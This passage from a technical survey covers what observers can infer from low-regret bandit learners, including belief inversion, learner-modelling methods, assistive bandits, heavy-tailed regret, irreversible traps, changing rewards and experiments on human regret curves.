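| True probability of arm 1 | Believed gap | Estimate if probability is 0.02 too low | Estimate if probability is 0.02 too high |
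|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.56 | None |

In the last case, the observer's estimate of the probability is above 1, so no gap fits. Even an estimate of exactly 1 would imply an infinite gap. This happens because Φ is almost flat near 0 and 1, so very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. The slope of the inverse function, which measures how much it magnifies errors, is about 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, 4 at 0.84 and 37 at 0.99. Any v that rises smoothly and levels off towards 0 and 1 has this problem.

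Petriconi and colleagues therefore invert only the rounds they call relevant. The observer can't see which arm is best, so they use the arm the demonstrator pulled most over the whole run as a reference. A round is relevant if the demonstrator pulled a different arm and both arms had a probability of at least γ, a threshold between 0 and 1/2. A higher γ keeps the inversion away from the unstable region but lowers coverage, the fraction of all rounds that are relevant.

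Low regret makes coverage worse. Every relevant round is a pull of an arm other than the reference arm, and a low-regret demonstrator pulls such arms in a vanishing fraction of rounds, so coverage tends to zero. The observer can recover beliefs while the demonstrator is still learning which arm is best, but gets little relevant data afterwards.

For a single relevant round, the error in the believed gap is at most the sum of the two uncertainties, times the steepest slope of the inverse function in the permitted range, times η, the largest error in the observer's probabilities. In the two-arm example, with η = 0.02 and estimated probabilities of at least 0.14, this is 0.3 × 5 × 0.02 = 0.03. To measure success over a whole run, Petriconi and colleagues add up the errors in the relevant rounds and divide by T, the number of all rounds. They prove that this average is at most

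c·η·[((α√2 + 1)·√G + 2α)/√T + (t* + 1)/T],

where c is the steepest slope, t* is the number of pulls of arms other than the reference arm, and G is the most information that T rewards could give about the arms, which grows only logarithmically. The bound requires γ to be more than 2η and the initial variances to be at most 1.

Low regret enters this bound only through t*/T, and it helps mainly by reducing the number of rounds that count. The average error would also tend to zero for an observer who ignored the record and always answered "zero", because the number of relevant rounds becomes negligible and the believed gaps in those rounds are bounded. That observer's bound has the same form, with c·η replaced by the largest possible z. For Φ with γ = 0.16 and η = 0.02, this factor is 0.10 for inversion and 0.99 for always answering "zero", so inversion's guarantee is about ten times better,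 but both guarantees improve at the same rate as the run gets longer. The average error within relevant rounds, which Petriconi and colleagues also report, is a better measure of how well the method works.

### What the observer must know or estimate

The hardest requirement to meet is knowing how likely the demonstrator is to choose each arm, because a single pull shows only which arm it chose. The cleanest solution is a demonstrator that updates its beliefs only after every n pulls, as some large online experiments do. Its probabilities stay fixed within each batch of n pulls, so the observer can estimate them by counting how often it plays each arm.

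With four arms and 20,000 rounds, batches of 500 rounds give probability estimates that are all within 0.094 of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. Batches of 2,000 reduce this error to 0.043. Since γ must be more than twice the error, it must exceed 0.19 with batches of 500 and 0.086 with batches of 2,000. Larger batches therefore let the observer invert more of the run, but they also slow the demonstrator's learning.

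If the demonstrator updates after every pull, the observer can count choices over a sliding window of recent rounds. Petriconi and colleagues tried windows of 20, 50 and 100 rounds in simulations. They offer no guarantee, because the demonstrator's beliefs may change within a window. The estimated probabilities generally became more accurate as the demonstrator settled down, but by then few rounds were relevant.

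The observer also needs to know the demonstrator's prior uncertainty and the noise level. A mistake about the prior matters less as the demonstrator gains experience. If the observer assumes an initial variance of 4 when it is 1, it calculates an uncertainty of 0.67 instead of 0.58 after two pulls, but 0.203 instead of 0.200 after 24. In simulations with four arms, errors were also largest early in the run, and a wrong prior for the best arm did the most harm because every inversion uses that arm.

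More pulls don't correct a mistaken assumption about the noise. If the observer in the two-arm example assumes a noise standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, both uncertainties nearly double and the estimated gap rises from 0.30 to 0.57. With more pulls, the ratio of the two gap estimates approaches two. An observer of SAE or UCB has the same problem of scale when it doesn't know how cautious the demonstrator is.

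Finally, the demonstrator may not use v-LITE sampling. Petriconi and colleagues compare such a demonstrator with a v-LITE sampler that has seen the same pulls and rewards. If the two samplers' probabilities always stay within ε of each other and their believed gaps within ε̃, the earlier bound holds with ε replacing η and ε̃ added. Thompson sampling with the same prior forms the same beliefs, so ε̃ is zero and only the probabilities differ. In the two-arm example, a Thompson sampler that believed the gap was 0.30 would play arm 1 with probability 0.91 instead of 0.84. An observer who inverted that probability with Φ would estimate a gap of 0.40.

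Petriconi and colleagues tested such mismatches on Thompson sampling and two other randomized rules. Maillard sampling plays each arm with a probability that falls exponentially with the product of its number of pulls and the square of its estimated gap. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration adds random noise to each arm's average, with less noise for arms pulled more often, and plays the arm with the highest total. The simulations had two, four or eight arms, 2,000 rounds and γ = 0.4. With two or four arms, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. With eight arms, hardly any rounds were relevant, and they warn that the low average error there doesn't indicate better inversion.

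These simulations tested the method under favourable conditions. The observer knew the demonstrator's exact probabilities, and the results include only runs in which those probabilities stayed within 0.2 of the reference sampler's. For Maillard sampling with eight arms and inversion by Φ, only three of 100 runs qualified. The threshold of 0.4 also restricts the test to rounds in which the demonstrator was nearly undecided. With Φ and uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.2, a relevant round cannot have a believed gap above 0.08.

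### Modelling how the agent improves

The observer can assume a rule for how the agent's behaviour changes from one stage to the next, instead of inverting each round separately. Alexis Jacq and three colleagues posed the problem this way in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* assumes a different update rule. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) try to recover the whole history of an agent's beliefs. None of these models requires the agent to have low regret.

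| Model | What the agent is assumed to do | What the observer recovers | What the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacq and colleagues | Improve steadily by "soft" updates | The reward | Behaviour from successive policies |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* | Move its policy in the direction that raises reward fastest | Weights on known reward features, up to scale | Batches of behaviour from successive policies |
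| Hüyük and colleagues, first algorithm | Update beliefs by Bayes' rule | True reward weights and beliefs at each step | Features of every option, the choices and the noise level |
| Hüyük and colleagues, second algorithm | Change its beliefs gradually | Beliefs at each step | Features, choices and a typical speed of change |

In a soft update, the agent calculates the long-run value of taking each action once and then following its old policy. It applies the softmax rule to these values, so its new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/λ). The difference between two actions' log probabilities, multiplied by λ, therefore equals the difference between their values, and the observer can work back from these differences to the rewards. In a bandit problem, Hüyük and colleagues interpret this model as an agent whose choices become less random over time. For example,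 if two arms differ in value by 0.2 and λ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the worse arm's share of the pulls falls from 27 to 12 per cent.

The method also assumes that each policy is better than the last. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* objects that many learning algorithms don't improve steadily, and neither do people. It assumes instead that the agent's policy depends on adjustable parameters θ, and that each update is a step of gradient ascent:

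θ_new = θ_old + (learning rate) × (gradient of expected reward).

Suppose an agent plays the better of two arms with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and the gap between the arms' mean rewards is 0.2. The gradient of expected reward with respect to θ is then p(1 − p) × 0.2. At p = 0.5, with a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 0.05 and p rises to 0.5125. An observer who sees the change in θ and knows the learning rate can divide 0.05 by 0.25 to recover the gap. At p = 0.99, the same gap raises p by only 0.00002, which is too little to detect in any realistic record. The gradient model is therefore also least informative when the agent has nearly finished learning.

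If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, a fast learner facing a small reward gap looks the same as a slow learner facing a large one. With two arms, the observer then learns only which arm is better. In larger problems, where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can still learn the relative weights.

The paper's algorithm, LOGEL, first estimates the agent's policy at each stage from a batch of its behaviour. It then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. In the theoretical analysis, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes per policy. Observing more updates also helps, but the error bound still includes a contribution from poorly measured gradients. The number of useful updates is also limited, because the agent's policy eventually becomes optimal. In a test on a small grid with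 five kinds of region, LOGEL recovered the weights from a single update when it had enough episodes, or from several updates with only five short episodes each.

LOGEL also recovered the weights when the agent in the grid used Q-learning and other methods that don't explicitly follow the gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. With simulated robots learning to hop or to reach for a target, LOGEL found useful rewards for both tasks, while the earlier method failed on hopping. This comparison gave LOGEL an advantage, because its designers supplied a few relevant features, such as the distance the robot had moved, while the earlier method had to fit a neural network.

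Hüyük and colleagues are more interested in how the agent's view of the reward has changed than in the true reward. Their main example is the allocation of donated livers. When an organ arrives, doctors choose among waiting patients who differ in features such as age, blood-type match and kidney function. They model the doctors as a single agent that scores each patient by a weighted sum of such features, and whose beliefs about the right weights change with experience. This is a contextual bandit problem, in which the options' features change every round.

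The changing features help the observer as changing prices do in an auction. Suppose doctors once chose a younger patient with a poor match over an older one with a good match, and now choose the older one. They must have come to give age less weight relative to the match. From many such choices, an observer can follow all the weights without seeing how any patient fared.

The first of their two algorithms assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every reward. It guesses the unseen rewards, works out the beliefs they would have produced, checks how well those beliefs explain the agent's choices, and repeats. The second assumes only that large jumps in belief are less likely than small ones, so it can follow an agent whose learning rule is unknown. But it can't distinguish a doctor who has learned that age matters less for survival from one who has come to care less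 about survival, because the weights would drift in the same way in both cases.

Hüyük and colleagues used records of patients registered for liver transplants in the United States from 1995 to 2020, with eight features for each possible match. Nobody can check inferred beliefs against what the doctors thought, so the researchers also had simulated agents choose matches between patients and organs from the records. These included an agent that never explores and one that learns the right weights and then partly forgets them. The average loss per decision may not tend to zero for either agent, so an observer who assumed low regret might reject both, even though their beliefs change over time.

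### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan and colleagues directly test whether an observer benefits more from a demonstrator with low regret or from one whose choices are informative. In their assistive bandit, described earlier, the robot chooses which arms to pull using only the person's suggestions.

Only one guarantee in the paper follows from the person's low regret. A robot that always pulls the arm she suggests learns nothing, and the pair does exactly as well as she would alone. If her regret grows logarithmically, so does the pair's.

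The other guarantees depend on how her suggestions relate to what she knows. If she already knows the arms and makes random mistakes, the robot can pull the arm she has suggested most often. The noisy chooser from earlier adds about 24 coins of regret every 1,000 rounds, but Chan and colleagues' bound implies that the robot's total expected regret with her never exceeds 0.57 coins.

Another guarantee covers a person who is still learning and most often suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far. Alone, she may settle on a bad arm after an unlucky start. To prevent this, the robot pulls every arm from time to time, less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most. She sees the rewards from these extra pulls, so her averages become accurate and the pair's average loss tends to zero. Chan and colleagues prove that without the extra pulls, a robot that follows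 a greedy learner's most frequent suggestion can get stuck with her on the wrong arm.

Even if the demonstrator has low regret when she acts alone, that wouldn't guarantee that such a robot succeeds either. Her low-regret guarantee assumes that she gets the arms she chooses, but the robot may overrule her and so change what she learns.

In the 50-round simulations, the player who did best alone was not the one who did best with a robot's help. The best player alone used the Gittins index, a rule that plans exploration almost optimally. Her average regret was 3.2 alone and rose to about 3.9 with a robot trained to help her. The win-stay, lose-shift player's regret fell from about 7.3 alone to 3.5 with help. The Gittins player did worse with help only because the robot's training was imperfect, since the robot could have copied her. But the other player's improvement is real, because the robot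 can work out every reward from her suggestions and do the learning for her.

The earlier five-choice test also ranks the rules by how much they reveal to an observer who knows them. The score is the logarithm of the probability density the observer assigns to the true means, and it is zero for an observer who has seen nothing.

| The person's rule | Score after five choices |
|---|---|
| Knows the best arm, with random mistakes | 1.55 |
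| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.95 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 |
| ε-greedy | 0.49 |
| Noisy upper confidence rule | 0.03 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 |

Thompson sampling is a standard low-regret algorithm, yet its first five choices reveal almost nothing, while a rule with linear regret is among the most informative. A Thompson sampler chooses almost at random at the start, so its later choices would reveal more. But even over all 50 rounds, the robot raised a Thompson sampler's reward by only 0.6 coins, compared with 3.75 for the win-stay, lose-shift player.

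A theorem explains part of this pattern. If the robot is to pick the best of N arms with an error rate of at most f, the person's choices must carry at least (1 − f)·log₂N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. With four arms and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 0.8 bits. With two arms the bound is negative, so it requires nothing. Across 12 simulated rules, pairs had lower regret when the person's first five choices carried more information (correlation −0.82). Many of the 12 were variants of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so they are not 12 independent tests. Within each family, though, less random players were easier to help.

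Informative choices therefore matter more to a helper than low regret, as long as the helper knows how to interpret them. A robot that assumed the person already knew the best arm reduced the rewards of four of the five kinds of learner. The advantage of an informative rule also depends on who pulls the arm. In another version of the game, the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. Robots trained for this version first explored on the person's behalf, then watched her choose, and finally played the arm they estimated to be best. Switching after every failure was a less attractive rule here, because the person had to play the arm she switched to and accept its reward.

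## When the guarantee says little about an actual run

A low-regret guarantee describes regret as the horizon grows without limit, but an observer has only one finite record. That record may be too short for the guarantee to apply, or it may come from one of the rare runs the guarantee doesn't cover. The demonstrator may also face an environment in which no agent could have low regret.

### Short horizons

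Suppose one arm pays a coin 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, so the gap Δ is 0.1, and the horizon T is 10,000 rounds. For SAE and UCB with the usual logarithmic margins, Guo and colleagues prove a regret bound of 32 ln T/Δ, which is about 2,950 here. But a demonstrator that played the worse arm in every round would have a regret of only 1,000, so the bound, though correct, doesn't rule out any sequence of choices.

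The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after about 33,000 rounds. A diner who ate out every evening would need about 90 years to make that many choices. An observer who assumes the most-played arm is the best will be right only if the better arm gets more than half of the pulls, which the bound guarantees only after about 71,500 rounds. With a gap of 0.01, the first threshold rises from 33,000 rounds to 4.9 million.

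UCB performs better than its loose bound guarantees. It typically pulls the worse arm about 880 times in 10,000 rounds, for a regret of 88. SAE does much worse, because its two margins shrink to 0.1 only after about 7,400 passes, or 14,700 rounds. At round 10,000 it is almost always still alternating between the arms, with a regret of 500, the same as if it chose at random. The observer sees 5,000 pulls of each arm and can't tell which is better, even though SAE's regret is logarithmic in the long run.

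The definition of a low-regret demonstrator is even weaker, since it also allows regret that grows like T/ln T. Suppose a demonstrator plays the worse arm in a fraction 1/ln T of T rounds. That is 11 per cent of 10,000 rounds, 7 per cent of a million and 5 per cent of a billion. After a billion rounds, its regret is about the same as that of the ε-greedy player with ε fixed at 0.1, which does not meet the definition.

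No finite record of play can confirm or refute the assumption that a demonstrator has low regret. A demonstrator that has played well so far might play badly from now on. However badly it has played, it will still have low regret if it switches to UCB in the next round, because its past losses are a fixed amount that becomes negligible as the run goes on.

To test the assumption, an observer has to state a rate with its constants, such as "regret of at most 2√T in 95 per cent of runs". Any record fits "regret of order √T" if the constant is large enough. With the stated constants, the limit after 10,000 rounds is 200, so a demonstrator that has pulled each of two arms 5,000 times stays within it only if the gap is at most 0.04. If the observer knows from another source that the gap is at least 0.1, the record is strong evidence against the assumption. Otherwise, the gap may just be small.

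### Rare runs with very high regret

At long horizons, a low-regret demonstrator may still fail badly in some runs, as long as the chance of this tends to zero. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study how quickly that chance falls for algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound exactly, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. These algorithms have the lowest expected regret possible in the long run. For many kinds of continuous reward, including normally distributed ones, Fan and Glynn prove that

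P(R_T > x) ≈ 1/x

for values of x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. The sign ≈ is loose here, because the result gives the power of x but not the constant in front. In a run of a million rounds, the chance of a regret above 1,000 is very roughly one in a thousand, and the chance of a regret above 100,000 is one in 100,000. Fan and Glynn call this a truncated Cauchy tail. A Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with extreme values so frequent that it has no mean, and the truncation is at the largest regret the horizon allows.

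This is not visible in typical runs. With two arms, a gap of 0.5 and normally distributed rewards with variance 1, earlier results by Fan and Glynn put the regret after a million rounds at about 55, with a standard deviation of 21. If regret followed a normal distribution, 10,000 would be more than 400 standard deviations above the mean and would almost never occur. With a Cauchy tail, regret exceeds 10,000 in very roughly one run in 10,000.

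When expected regret grows like ln T, Markov's inequality limits the chance of a regret above x to at most a constant times (ln T)/x. These algorithms come close to this limit, and their average squared regret grows roughly in proportion to T even though their average regret grows only like ln T.

The usual cause is bad luck with the best arm at the start. KL-UCB scores each arm by the highest mean that is still plausible given its rewards, and plays the arm with the highest score. Suppose the best arm, which gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, gives none on its first m pulls. In round t its score is 1 − t^(−1/m). The demonstrator won't try it again until this score exceeds 0.7, roughly the other arm's mean reward, which can't happen before round (1/0.3)^m. After four failures that is round 123, and after eight it is about round 15,000. Eight initial failures keep the demonstrator on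 the worse arm for nearly all of a 10,000-round run, giving a regret of almost 1,000. The chance of this is 0.2^8, or about one in 390,000.

Each further failure makes the wait 3.3 times longer and the event five times less likely. The chance of a wait longer than x therefore falls like x^(−1.34), because ln 5/ln 3.33 = 1.34. Fan and Glynn derive the same exponent for these two arms. The tail is lighter than 1/x because an arm that pays one coin or nothing can't pay less than nothing. Normally distributed rewards have no lower limit, so a single very low reward can make the demonstrator abandon the arm. For arms that pay one coin or nothing, the exponent gets closer to 1 as the means get closer together, and it is 1.03 for means of 0.71 and 0.7.

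Early good luck with the worse arm does much less harm than early bad luck with the best arm. The demonstrator keeps pulling the worse arm, so that arm's observed average soon falls to its true mean. To mislead the demonstrator for most of a run, the good luck would have to last for a number of pulls proportional to T, whereas bad luck with the best arm needs to last for only about ln T pulls. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with large regret, the demonstrator's averages for the worse arms are almost always close to the true means. The demonstrator instead underestimates the best arm, which it has almost stopped pulling.

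### Rewards that the algorithm wasn't designed for

The demonstrator in these examples makes correct assumptions about its rewards. The version of KL-UCB for normally distributed rewards takes an assumed variance as input, and the tail gets heavier if the true variance is higher. Fan and Glynn show that with two arms, the tail's exponent is the assumed variance divided by the true one.

| True variance relative to assumed variance | Chance of regret above x, roughly | Growth of expected regret, roughly |
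|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/x | ln T |
| 1.5 times | x^(−0.67) | T^0.33 |
| 2 times | x^(−0.5) | T^0.5 |
| 4 times | x^(−0.25) | T^0.75 |

In a run of 10,000 rounds, the chance that the demonstrator plays the worse arm most of the time is very roughly one in 10,000 if the assumed variance is correct. The chance rises to one in 100 if the true variance is twice the assumed one, and to one in 10 if it is four times as high.

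The algorithm also assumes that an arm's successive rewards are independent. Suppose the better arm still pays 80 per cent of the time but does so in streaks, paying with probability 0.875 after a success and 0.5 after a failure. A demonstrator that checked only how often the arm pays would notice nothing unusual. But the chance of eight failures at the start is now 0.2 × 0.5^7, or one in 640, and the exponent drops from 1.34 to 0.58. (In this model a streak pauses while the demonstrator plays the other arm.)

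All of these demonstrators have low regret by the definition, since even T^0.75 is sublinear. An observer who knows only that the demonstrator has low regret therefore can't tell whether one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong or one in ten.

### The price of a thinner tail

Wider margins make disastrous runs rarer because the demonstrator needs more evidence before it abandons an arm. Fan and Glynn modify KL-UCB so that it requires 1 + b times as much evidence, which multiplies both the expected regret and the tail's exponent by 1 + b. With b = 1, the better arm in the example goes unused for as long only if it fails sixteen times at the start, rather than eight, which has a chance of about one in 150 billion. Doubling the evidence also keeps expected regret logarithmic for normally distributed rewards if their true variance is at most twice the assumed variance. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm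 can achieve the thinner tail on every instance without this increase in expected regret.

The demonstrators that Guo and colleagues study are already cautious in this way. Their margins are twice as wide as those KL-UCB would use for normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1/4, the highest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1. This corresponds to b = 3, or four times as much exploration. The wider margins keep the probability that the demonstrators' regret bound fails to at most order 1/T³, but they also make regret well above the lowest possible. Heavy tails are therefore a bigger problem for an observer who assumes only low regret than for one who knows the demonstrator uses these margins.

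Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, work out how much a demonstrator can reduce the risk by accepting faster growth in expected regret. If expected regret on each instance may grow like T^β, for some β above zero, the chance of linear regret can fall like

exp(−c·T^β)

for some constant c, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can make it fall faster. With β = 1/4, T^β is 10 after 10,000 rounds and 100 after 100 million. If c were 1, the chance of linear regret would fall from about one in 22,000 to practically zero. They achieve this rate with a version of successive elimination whose margins are wider by a factor that grows with T. Misjudging the noise in the rewards then changes only the constants and not the rate at which expected regret grows.

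The exploration parameter α that Guo and colleagues use has the same effect as β. Raising α therefore improves the observer's estimates and makes the demonstrator much less likely to settle on the wrong arm. The observer gets both benefits from a demonstrator that explores more than it needs to for its own average reward.

A demonstrator is better protected against large regret if it knows when the run will end. Simchi-Levi and colleagues show that without that knowledge, the chance of regret above x can fall only like exp(−c·x^β). For a run of 100 million rounds with β = 1/4, the chance of regret above 10,000 then falls like exp(−10c), compared with exp(−100c) when the horizon is known. A demonstrator that doesn't know the horizon must explore its first 10,000 rounds as if the run might end there, which leaves it less protected against an early mistake. The difference largely disappears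 for regret close to the maximum, where x is nearly proportional to the number of rounds.

A demonstrator can avoid heavy-tailed regret and still do well on the hardest instances, where the gaps are small relative to the horizon. On these instances, its expected regret can match the slowest possible growth rate, √T, up to logarithmic factors, while its chance of linear regret stays exponentially small. In exchange, it must give up logarithmic regret on easier instances.

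Most of these exact results cover families of rewards in which the mean determines the whole distribution. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, April 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes, such as all distributions on a fixed interval. It proves a lower limit on the tail for any algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret over its class. The exponent depends on a ratio. The numerator measures how unlikely the best arm is to produce rewards like those of a bad arm, and the denominator measures how quickly such rewards would lead the demonstrator to give up on the best arm. For the arms that pay 80 and 70 per cent of the time, the ratio is again 1.34, so a demonstrator that has the lowest expected regret over all rewards between 0 and 1 is no safer on these arms than one designed for coin-flip rewards.

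Panda and Agrawal also prove an upper limit for a generalised version of KL-UCB, and show that it matches the lower limit when rewards take finitely many values. They find that two standard broad classes of reward distributions don't meet the condition under which the tail is exactly 1/x on every instance. For rewards with a bounded average square, their counterexample is an arm that always pays exactly 1. That arm can't have an unlucky start, so the example gives little reassurance about arms with noisy rewards.

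### When the most-played arm is the wrong one

In the run with eight early failures, the demonstrator pulls the better arm at most eight times and the worse one more than 9,990 times. An observer who assumes the most-played arm is best ranks the two arms in the wrong order. If the observer also knows that the best mean is 0.8, it assigns this value to the arm that has a mean of 0.7. Methods like those of Guo and colleagues also get the gap wrong, because they recover the difference between the demonstrator's averages, here 0 and about 0.7. The observer would therefore conclude that the better arm succeeds about 10 per cent of the time.

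An observer can't detect the mistake from the record, because the demonstrator would pull the arms in much the same way if the neglected arm really gave almost no reward. If the run continued, the demonstrator would return to the arm after about 22,000 rounds and probably start to play it more, so the observer could correct their view of the arm with a longer record. Records from other demonstrators facing the same arms would help sooner. If each run independently has a one in a hundred chance of going wrong, at least two of three runs go wrong only about once in 3,300 cases.

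If the observer wants to know the demonstrator's beliefs, as Petriconi and colleagues do, such a run isn't misleading in the same way, because the demonstrator does believe the neglected arm is bad. But the demonstrator may settle on one arm within a few dozen rounds, which leaves few relevant rounds from which to infer those beliefs.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

In a bandit problem every arm stays available, so a bad pull wastes only one round. In many real problems, a mistake can also rule out later choices. For example, a firm that goes bankrupt while testing prices can't use what it has learned.

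Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that pays a coin every round, the other to a room that pays nothing, and neither room has an exit. Whatever rule the agent uses, it picks the wrong door with probability at least one half in at least one of the two arrangements of the rooms. If it picks wrong, it misses out on a coin in every later round, so no agent has low regret on both arrangements.

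In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Jan Leike and three colleagues identify a condition that excludes such traps. Their agent draws a possible environment from its beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They prove that its expected future reward approaches the best it could get from its current position. This alone doesn't imply low regret, since an agent stuck in the room that gives no reward is already doing as well as it can from there. To prove sublinear regret, they also assume recoverability. This means that, whatever the agent has done, the expected value of its best attainable future reward must approach, over time, what it would have been if the agent had acted optimally from the start.

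*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, 2021) examines what happens without such an assumption. An agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment has to keep testing actions that look bad, much as a low-regret demonstrator has to keep checking inferior arms. Some of those actions may be fatal, and the paper proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability one. It proposes a more modest standard, in which the agent explores by handing control to a mentor and only has to approach the mentor's performance.

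When some choices are fatal, a sensible agent never tries some options, so an observer can no longer count on evidence about every option. The agent's record shows that it thought the untried options too risky to test, but not how bad they are.

### Rewards that keep changing

Low regret can also be unattainable if the best arm keeps changing. Suppose one of two arms, chosen at random before each of 10,000 rounds, pays a coin and the other pays nothing. Any learner collects 5,000 coins on average, while someone who always chose the right arm would collect 10,000. Every learner's expected regret against the best arm in each round is therefore half the number of rounds, which is linear. The same learner still has low regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight, averaging only about 40 coins.

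Slower changes cause the same problem if they never stop. Suppose one arm pays a coin 80 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and every 1,000 rounds the better arm is picked again at random. Telling the arms apart takes roughly 150 pulls of each, so a learner that starts again after each change loses about 15 coins per 1,000 rounds. A better learner might lose less, but no learner has any information about which arm is better in the first round after a change, so the average loss per round does not shrink to zero. Regret against the best moving choice can be sublinear only if unpredictable changes of this size become rarer as the run goes on.

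An observer who assumes that the arms' mean rewards are fixed can also misread a competent agent when those means change. An agent that expects changes should keep retrying the arm that was worse last time. The observer may conclude from this that the gap between the arms is small, or that the agent never learns.

Changes that affect all arms equally are easier to handle because they don't change the gaps between arms. For example, hot days might shorten all of a laboratory's battery lifetimes without changing which charging protocol is best or by how much. The demonstrator still has to avoid rating a protocol highly just because it was tested on cool days. Simchi-Levi and colleagues extend their method to rewards with a shared baseline that moves from round to round, and obtain similar limits on the chance of high regret.

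The definition was never meant for traps or changing rewards. Guo and colleagues state it for arms with fixed reward distributions that don't depend on past actions, and in that setting low regret is attainable and well defined. An observer who relies on the guarantee therefore also has to check that the rewards are fixed in this way. This may be easy in a battery laboratory, where each test uses a new battery and a ruined one doesn't affect the next. It is harder with a film viewer, whose tastes may change over the years and who may enjoy her fourth thriller of the week less because she has just seen three.

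## Whether people and firms have sublinear regret

Regret bounds can be proved for algorithms but not for people or firms, so only data can show whether people and firms fit the low-regret assumption. The main alternative assumption is that people make mistakes at a steady rate, however long they have been choosing. The two assumptions predict different behaviour late in a long record, but laboratory records of people's choices tend to be short, and in records from real markets nobody knows what the bidders' goals were.

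### A steady rate of mistakes

The rival model is noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann choice, which is the softmax rule introduced earlier with a noise level λ that never changes. Under this model, people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher. With λ = 0.1, a person picks the worse of two arms 38 per cent of the time if the gap between them is 0.05, 12 per cent if it is 0.2, and less than 1 per cent if it is 0.5.

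The best argument for a fixed noise level is that many causes of mistakes don't go away with practice. Someone who has ordered lunch at the same café for ten years can still misread the menu or answer before thinking. *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2013) lists noise among the features that any model of people in bandit problems should capture. It suggests that the noise may reflect limits on what people can compute, or that people may use randomness as a low-effort way of solving problems.

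A noisily rational person isn't a low-regret demonstrator, because a fixed noise level makes regret grow linearly, as explained earlier. But the slope is small. With two arms, the average loss per round is

Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/λ)).

This loss is never more than about 0.28λ, whatever the gap, because mistakes are rare when the gap is large and lose little when it is small. With λ = 0.1, that is at most about 0.028 per round. A noisily rational person can therefore have low average regret for a lifetime without having sublinear regret, so a low average measured over one period doesn't show that regret is sublinear.

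A learner and a noisy chooser look different only in long records. The standard noisy model describes someone who already knows how often each arm pays, whereas a learner has to find out. Suppose the arms pay 70 and 50 per cent of the time, the learner pulls the worse one about 11.5 ln t times in t rounds (the Lai–Robbins rate), and the noisy chooser has λ = 0.1.

| Rounds | Worse-arm pulls by the noisy chooser | Worse-arm pulls by the learner |
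|---|---|---|
| 1 to 500 | 60 | 71 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 119 | 79 |
| 5,001 to 10,000 | 596 | 8 |

A psychologist who stopped after 500 rounds would conclude that the noisy chooser was the more competent of the two.

An agent that chooses noisily can still have low regret if the noise fades. Reverdy and colleagues study upper credible limit (UCL), a relative of UCB that starts from prior beliefs about the arms. Its noisy version applies softmax to the arms' scores (estimated mean plus margin), and in round t it sets the noise level to the smallest difference between any two scores, divided by 2 ln t. The chance that noise makes the agent pick a particular lower-scoring arm is then at most 1/t². These chances add up to no more than 1.65 over infinitely many rounds, so noise causes at most 1.65 extra pulls of each bad arm on average. Reverdy and colleagues prove that regret stays logarithmic if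 the agent starts with no information about the arms.

So the question is whether people's noise fades as they gain experience. Reverdy and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that it fades on this particular schedule, and they model their participants with a fixed noise level.

### Regret curves from 326 people

They ran an experiment to see directly how individual people's regret grows. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and told them their pay would depend on the points they collected. Each participant saw a grid of 100 squares and made 90 choices. Clicking a square gave its mean reward plus a random whole number from −5 to 5. The means averaged 30 points, and the best was about 60. The means changed in only one direction across the grid, so there were ten lines of ten equally good squares. Participants had either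 1.5 or 6 seconds for each choice, and if they ran out of time, the computer repeated their last one.

Of the 417 participants, 326 played this standard version once. The rest played only variants that restricted which square they could choose next. Reverdy and colleagues calculated each person's regret after every choice, fitted three curves to it, and classified the person by the curve that fitted best.

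| Best-fitting curve | Formula | Share of participants | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | 59.2% | 193 |
| Power | at^b | 19.3% | 63 |
| Logarithmic | a + b ln t | 21.5% | 70 |

Most people's regret appeared linear. Regret averaged over all participants fitted a power curve with an exponent of about 0.9, which is only slightly sublinear. At that exponent, the loss per choice falls by 7 per cent each time the number of choices doubles, so halving it would take about a thousand times as many choices.

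The percentages also make the classification look clearer than it is. The three groups' average curves were indistinguishable for about the first 30 choices, and the linear and power groups differed significantly only near the end. Reverdy and colleagues first count the power group among the 40.8 per cent who performed well, but later put it with the linear group as low performers.

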